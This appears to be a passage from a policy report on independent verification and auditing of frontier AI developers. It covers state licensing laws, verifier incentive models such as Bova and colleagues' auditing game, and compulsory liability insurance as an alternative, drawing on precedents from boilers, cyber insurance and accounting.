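The pilot could produce useful evidence if Connecticut had someone repeat a random sample of the IVOs' work. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would be less informative, because careful companies are probably more likely to volunteer.

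Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology and science to recommend legislation for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act replaced a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme because it would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It had apparently not become law by late October, when the Transparency Coalition still described federal audit rules as coming "eventually".

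Some developers have asked for more than California requires. In June, Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers of advanced AI to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of each developer's latest risk report. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reports.

### Competing on leniency

Hadfield and Clark want verifiers to compete because competition should produce better methods. An essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier could also win clients by being easier to satisfy. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead.

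Supporters can reply that a lenient IVO may lose its license. Under the earlier inequality, p × L > q × F, honesty pays if the chance and cost of exposure outweigh the chance and cost of losing the client. If exposure costs a verifier its license, and with it n clients of equal value, L becomes n × F and the condition simplifies to

p × n > q

Let q be 0.5, as before. A verifier with ten clients then has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. With three clients, the chance must be above about 17 percent. Both thresholds double if officials revoke the license in only half the cases they discover.

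Licensing works best in a large market, and the frontier AI market is small. If there are only five approved verifiers, officials may also hesitate to remove one, because the other four might not have enough staff to take over its clients. In Gujarat, many auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for doing so.

In California, a verifier that lost IVO status would lose less than the formula assumes, because it could keep selling covered audits as long as it stayed on the registry. Removal from the registry is the more serious threat, but it will not be possible until 2029.

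Inspecting verifiers would make their misconduct more likely to be detected. Neither California law requires routine inspections. The agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, but outsiders will seldom see the audit reports, so they will rarely know that something is wrong. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for ten years, so inspectors could examine it if the legislature later funded inspections.

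Hadfield and Clark propose to counter leniency by judging verifiers by results. This could work for frequent harms. If banks overseen by one verifier approve three times as much fraud as similar banks overseen by another, officials will see the difference within months. Catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose the clients of a careful verifier have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and the clients of a lenient one have a 3 percent chance. After five years, the lenient verifier has an 86 percent chance of a clean record (0.97^5), compared with 95 percent for the careful one.

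Officials could judge verifiers by their clients' test results instead of by actual harm. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A verifier judged by a poor test would learn to get its clients through that test. Hadfield and Clark themselves accept that regulatory markets will not always work, and catastrophic risk may be one of the areas where these markets work least well.

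### When private auditors have a reason to do good work

Bova and colleagues (2024) use game theory to study a related problem in *Both eyes open*. They assume that good auditing costs more than companies will pay, so a government that wants it has to subsidize it. But the government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must have an auditor. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. In the main example, auditors with good tools catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, and auditors without them catch none. The company sees which kind of auditor it has and then decides whether to develop its AI safely. Skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, which helps the company reach the market first, but it brings a 60 percent risk of disaster. If the auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow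 down to half the safe speed.

Under these assumptions, a company behaves safely if its auditor is good and takes risks if its auditor is bad. Bova and colleagues compare an "adversarial" incentive, which pays the auditor a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays every auditor but makes it return the money if it misses an unsafe company. Both pay 1.2 units, and good tools cost 1 unit more than the auditor can earn back from clients.

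| | Good auditor, safe company | Bad auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Payment that can be lost | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters companies from taking risks and then has no unsafe companies left to catch. It has paid for its tools but earns no bounty, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks. With the vigilant payment, the good auditor earns more because it is paid for deterrence as well as detection.

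Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Bounties made almost no difference. Vigilant payments led many auditors to invest, but some became complacent once companies were behaving safely. Very large payments encouraged heavy auditing even where the risks were low, which slowed companies down for little benefit. Combining the two incentives worked less well than vigilant payments alone.

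The model has some gaps that matter for IVOs. Companies are matched with auditors, so they cannot reject a good auditor and look for a lenient one. Its bad auditors are ineffective, but they do not hide anything for a client. The benefits also weakened when the researchers reduced the number of AI companies to about ten, which is closer to the number of frontier developers.

The government also has to discover what the auditors missed. The model assumes that it always does. If it succeeds only with probability d, a bad auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time and earns 1.2 × (1 − d) on average. In this extension, which is not in the paper, good auditing pays only if

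0.2 > 1.2 × (1 − d)

so d must be above 83 percent. A payment of 2.5 would reduce that to 40 percent, but larger payments make excessive auditing more likely. A preprint of the same paper, *Both eyes open* (2023), concludes that regulatory markets balance safety and overregulation much better than direct government regulation, but only if a vigilant government regulator watches them. Governments therefore can't use licensed verifiers as a way to avoid hiring their own experts.

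None of the laws discussed here pays auditors in this way. A license could have a similar effect if a verifier would lose it, and the income it brings, for missing something serious. SB 813 lists six matters that the agency must consider when deciding how a verifier can lose its designation, including conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. The list also includes incompetence but not missing a dangerous fault, though the agency could treat such a miss as a sign of incompetence. It could write this into the procedures it is due to publish by 2028.

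### Whether California's scheme avoids known failures

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York's hiring law as too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

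SB 813 avoids that mistake by covering any AI system and any kind of risk. An IVO could examine discrimination, emotional dependence on a chatbot, or biological weapons, but the bill does not require it to examine any of them. A developer could ask for a review of its strongest area, as HireVue was able to do without a law, and a state-designated verifier would now conduct it.

The law also gives industry a more certain role than the public in identifying standards. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer, labor and civil-society groups only "as appropriate". The commission in the July version would have had one seat reserved for civil society and another for someone representing workers.

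Removing the liability shield was the most important protection for people harmed by AI, since they can still sue a company that has passed an audit. The publication requirements are weaker. Each year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not what it found. Developers can therefore publish good reports and keep bad ones private unless a court orders their release. The legislature could largely correct this by requiring each IVO to list its audits every year, with the scope and conclusion of each.

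## Compulsory insurance as an alternative to developer-chosen auditors

A licensed verifier that clears an unsafe developer may lose its license, but others bear the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would give the verifier's job to insurers, who would have to pay for the damage. In a July 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, he argues that the law should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which compensates people the policyholder has harmed, up to a limit. The insurer would judge each developer's safety and would choose and pay any outside auditor.

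### How an insurer would change the auditor's incentives

An auditor who works for an insurer risks losing future work for missing dangers rather than for reporting them. If the auditor misses a danger, the insurer charges too little for the policy and pays the resulting claims. Exaggerated warnings also hurt the insurer, because they lead it to overprice the policy and lose the developer to a competitor.

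Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the tools that insurers use to keep their clients careful. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the paper. For a frontier developer, the tools could work like this:

1. The insurer has an auditor examine the developer and sets the premium, the yearly price, from the result. Weil expects insurers to charge more when they cannot evaluate a system well, so a secretive developer would have a reason to give the auditor more access.
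2. The developer pays the first part of any loss itself. This deductible counters moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.
3. The policy lists exclusions, such as harm from a model released without an agreed test. The auditor then has to find out whether the developer ran the test.
4. The insurer keeps a right to inspect during the year. A new frontier training run or a release of model weights would lead to a fresh assessment, and the insurer could refuse further coverage until the developer fixes a problem.

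Exclusions and inspections could easily fail to improve safety. An insurer can reduce its payouts by excluding more kinds of harm, which makes nobody safer and may leave victims with a claim against a bankrupt company. A compulsory insurance law would therefore have to limit exclusions.

Insurers may also prefer not to inspect. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. An insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it may itself be sued. A legal duty to inspect would therefore be more reliable than a right to inspect.

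### What a $1 billion policy makes worthwhile

Suppose a developer has a $1 billion policy and a 1 percent chance each year of causing harm that uses up all of it. The insurer's expected loss is 1% × $1 billion, or $10 million a year. If an audit leads to repairs that cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the insurer's expected loss falls by $5 million a year. That could justify a $1 million audit, which is roughly the estimated price at the second assurance level.

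A smaller policy weakens the case. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The same repairs would save the insurer $1.5 million with that limit and $250,000 with a $50 million limit, the most that AIUC offers. Even the most basic frontier audit is estimated to cost more than $250,000.

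The incentive nearly disappears when most of the possible harm lies above the limit. Suppose the developer also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and another $1 million audit would remove that danger. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so society would gain far more from the audit than it costs. But the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year and it would save money by skipping the audit.

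Weil accepts that for extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants the government to keep overseeing those risks directly.

### Boilers, wiring and cars

Steam boilers are the usual success story. Weil writes that insurers built the inspection regimes behind boiler safety, but he gives no figures on how many explosions they prevented, so the example is better evidence that insurers can run inspections than that the inspections made boilers much safer. Boilers are also an easier case than AI, because inspectors can look for familiar kinds of physical damage, and an explosion at one site does not cause explosions elsewhere.

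Weil writes that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and supporters of licensed verifiers cite this as proof that having companies pay for their own testing can work. Weil replies that buyers want safe appliances because unsafe ones would hurt them, whereas a rogue AI model might attack a company that had never dealt with its developer.

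The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Trout cites a study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Car insurers also tested how well vehicles withstood crashes long before the federal government did. But another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance, because monitoring and deductibles mostly repair a problem that insurance itself creates. Trout notes that they regard a deductible as simply the uninsured part of a loss.

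Trout answers that even a small deductible can change behavior considerably. He also argues that the effect of insurance depends on how careful the client already is. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, so an insurer might make it more careful on balance. This argument supports very large policies much better than modest ones. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, so a $1 billion policy would add little to what it could already pay victims, and the main benefit would be an auditor that Anthropic had not chosen.

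### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to reduce clients' risk.

Insurers assessed most clients with long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its encryption and login checks properly. They based premiums largely on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might still pay the same premium. More accurate methods existed, but many insurers avoided them for fear of annoying clients.

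Insurers did not learn much from their own claims either. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept details of missing safeguards out of the record because an opponent could use those details in court. Insurers did not expect the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums when it came.

CSIS blames this failure on a lack of tools for verifying clients' security and recommends licensed verifiers to supply them for AI. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, funded the CSIS report. Better tools would help but would not stop insurers from winning clients by asking fewer questions. A legal minimum for the assessment would address that more directly, though officials would have to decide what a good AI assessment includes.

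### Ronen's plan for company accounts

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, has long argued that insurers should appoint financial auditors. Under his plan, a company buys coverage that compensates investors for losses caused by false accounts. As PropertyCasualty360's *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (2002) explains, the insurer hires the auditor, and the public can see the amount of coverage and the premium. Investors would have reason to distrust a company that paid a high premium for very little coverage.

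*The Economist* called this plan the "most elegant solution" to conflicts of interest in auditing, in a 2014 article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014). The plan was by then at least 12 years old and still only a suggestion, so it offers no results. It would also be easier to carry out than Weil's plan, since accounting has detailed rules and shareholders usually notice when they have lost money.

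### What insurers are doing about AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, released forms, effective January 2026, for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites reporting by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 percent of these requests.

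Some exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage merely because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. By July 2026, more insurers were taking an interest in the standard exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

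An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to audit anyone's AI. A smaller group of companies sells coverage that depends on some kind of check:

| Seller | What the client must do or accept | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Certification against a standard called AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter | Losses from AI agents, up to $50 million |
| Munich Re | An agreed target for accuracy or errors | Performance below the target |
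| QBE | Proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act | Fines under the act |
| Harbor (planned) | Monitoring of all the client's AI agents, with power to block their actions | The remaining risk |

The AIUC and Munich Re details come from CSIS, QBE's from AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and Harbor's from Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). All four companies profit if customers believe that their checks make AI safe enough to insure. Even so, AIUC's arrangement resembles a small-scale version of Weil's proposal, because a company with its own money at risk requires the tests. The policies are too new for anyone to know whether clients that pass the tests go on to have fewer claims.

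### Setting a price without past losses

No frontier model has yet caused the kind of disaster that a large policy would cover, so insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a premium. Weil replies that insurers have covered new technologies before. They insured satellite launches before any satellite losses and, from 1957, nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell the policy, and it can charge more when it has little evidence.

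This is a good reason to think insurers could sell the policies, but it does not show that safer developers would pay lower premiums. An insurer can make money by charging every developer a high premium, without knowing which of them are careful. Trout finds that insurers can generally price dangers they have identified but struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

Another essay in AI Frontiers proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as its terrorism insurance program already does for attacks. This would improve estimates of how much damage a disaster would cause more than estimates of how likely one is. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which would improve estimates of how often harms occur, at least for the more common kinds.

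### Losses too large, or too many at once

Insurance works best when clients have accidents independently. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one defect could harm all of them in the same week. Such a defect mainly threatens insurers that cover the businesses, because an insurer that covers only the developer owes no more than one policy's limit. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker that arranges such policies, has said that the industry lacks the capacity to cover frontier developers fully.

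A government that required more coverage than anyone sells would in effect ban frontier development. Weil thinks a developer should slow down if it cannot afford the premium for its practices. That makes sense if the premium reflects real danger. But if insurers refuse to sell at any price because they don't understand the technology, even careful developers would have to stop.

Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage above the limit when any of them causes a catastrophe. US nuclear operators already have a similar duty. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then monitor one another and might set up joint insurance. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI sketches three layers of coverage: about $500 million of private insurance, an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and government money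 above that. The government layer would need careful limits because a promise of public money can make developers less cautious.

Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the harm done, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. He argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as containing models during tests, also reduce the risk of much larger losses. This is plausible for containment and for protecting weights from theft, but less so for research into whether a model deceives its developers, which may do little to reduce next year's insurance claims.

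### The developer still chooses its insurer

Weil's proposal takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, but the developer could still look for an undemanding insurer. Weil expects such insurers to lose money because their premiums would be too low to cover claims. But disasters are so rare that a lenient insurer, like a lenient licensed verifier, could easily keep a clean record for years. During that time, the insurer could look well run even while charging half the proper premium.

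Regulators overseeing compulsory insurance would need some AI specialists, though fewer than if they audited the developers themselves. Regulators already check whether insurers hold enough money to pay claims, and Weil says this would not require expertise in AI. But they can hardly tell whether an insurer has set aside enough for AI disasters without some idea of how likely those disasters are.

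A developer could also avoid outside scrutiny by insuring itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. Trout would ban captives that only insure their owner. He also prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, whereas Weil relies on competition. With one insurer, developers could not shop around, and the insurer would keep more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for. But if the insurer were a mutual, developers would own the body that audits them. Each would want strict audits of the others because it would share the cost of their accidents, but they might all agree to keep audits cheap.

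### Harms that never become claims

An insurer pays only when someone discovers a harm, traces it to the developer and has a legal right to compensation. A job applicant may never learn that biased software rejected her. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the victim of a cyberattack may not know the attacker used AI. Contracts reduce claims further. For example, OpenAI's standard terms cap most of its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

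Insurers therefore have little reason to look for such harms, and they can sometimes save more by helping a client win lawsuits than by making its product safer. Trout proposes making liability clearer and stricter, so that a developer has to pay for certain harms even if nobody can prove it was careless. Insurers would then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness, though harms that nobody notices would still cost them nothing.

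Publishing the audits creates another conflict. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. But a frank assessment of a developer's failings would help people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay the damages. Insurers could instead give the full assessment confidentially to a regulator and publish the premium, deductible and policy limit, much as Ronen proposed for company accounts.
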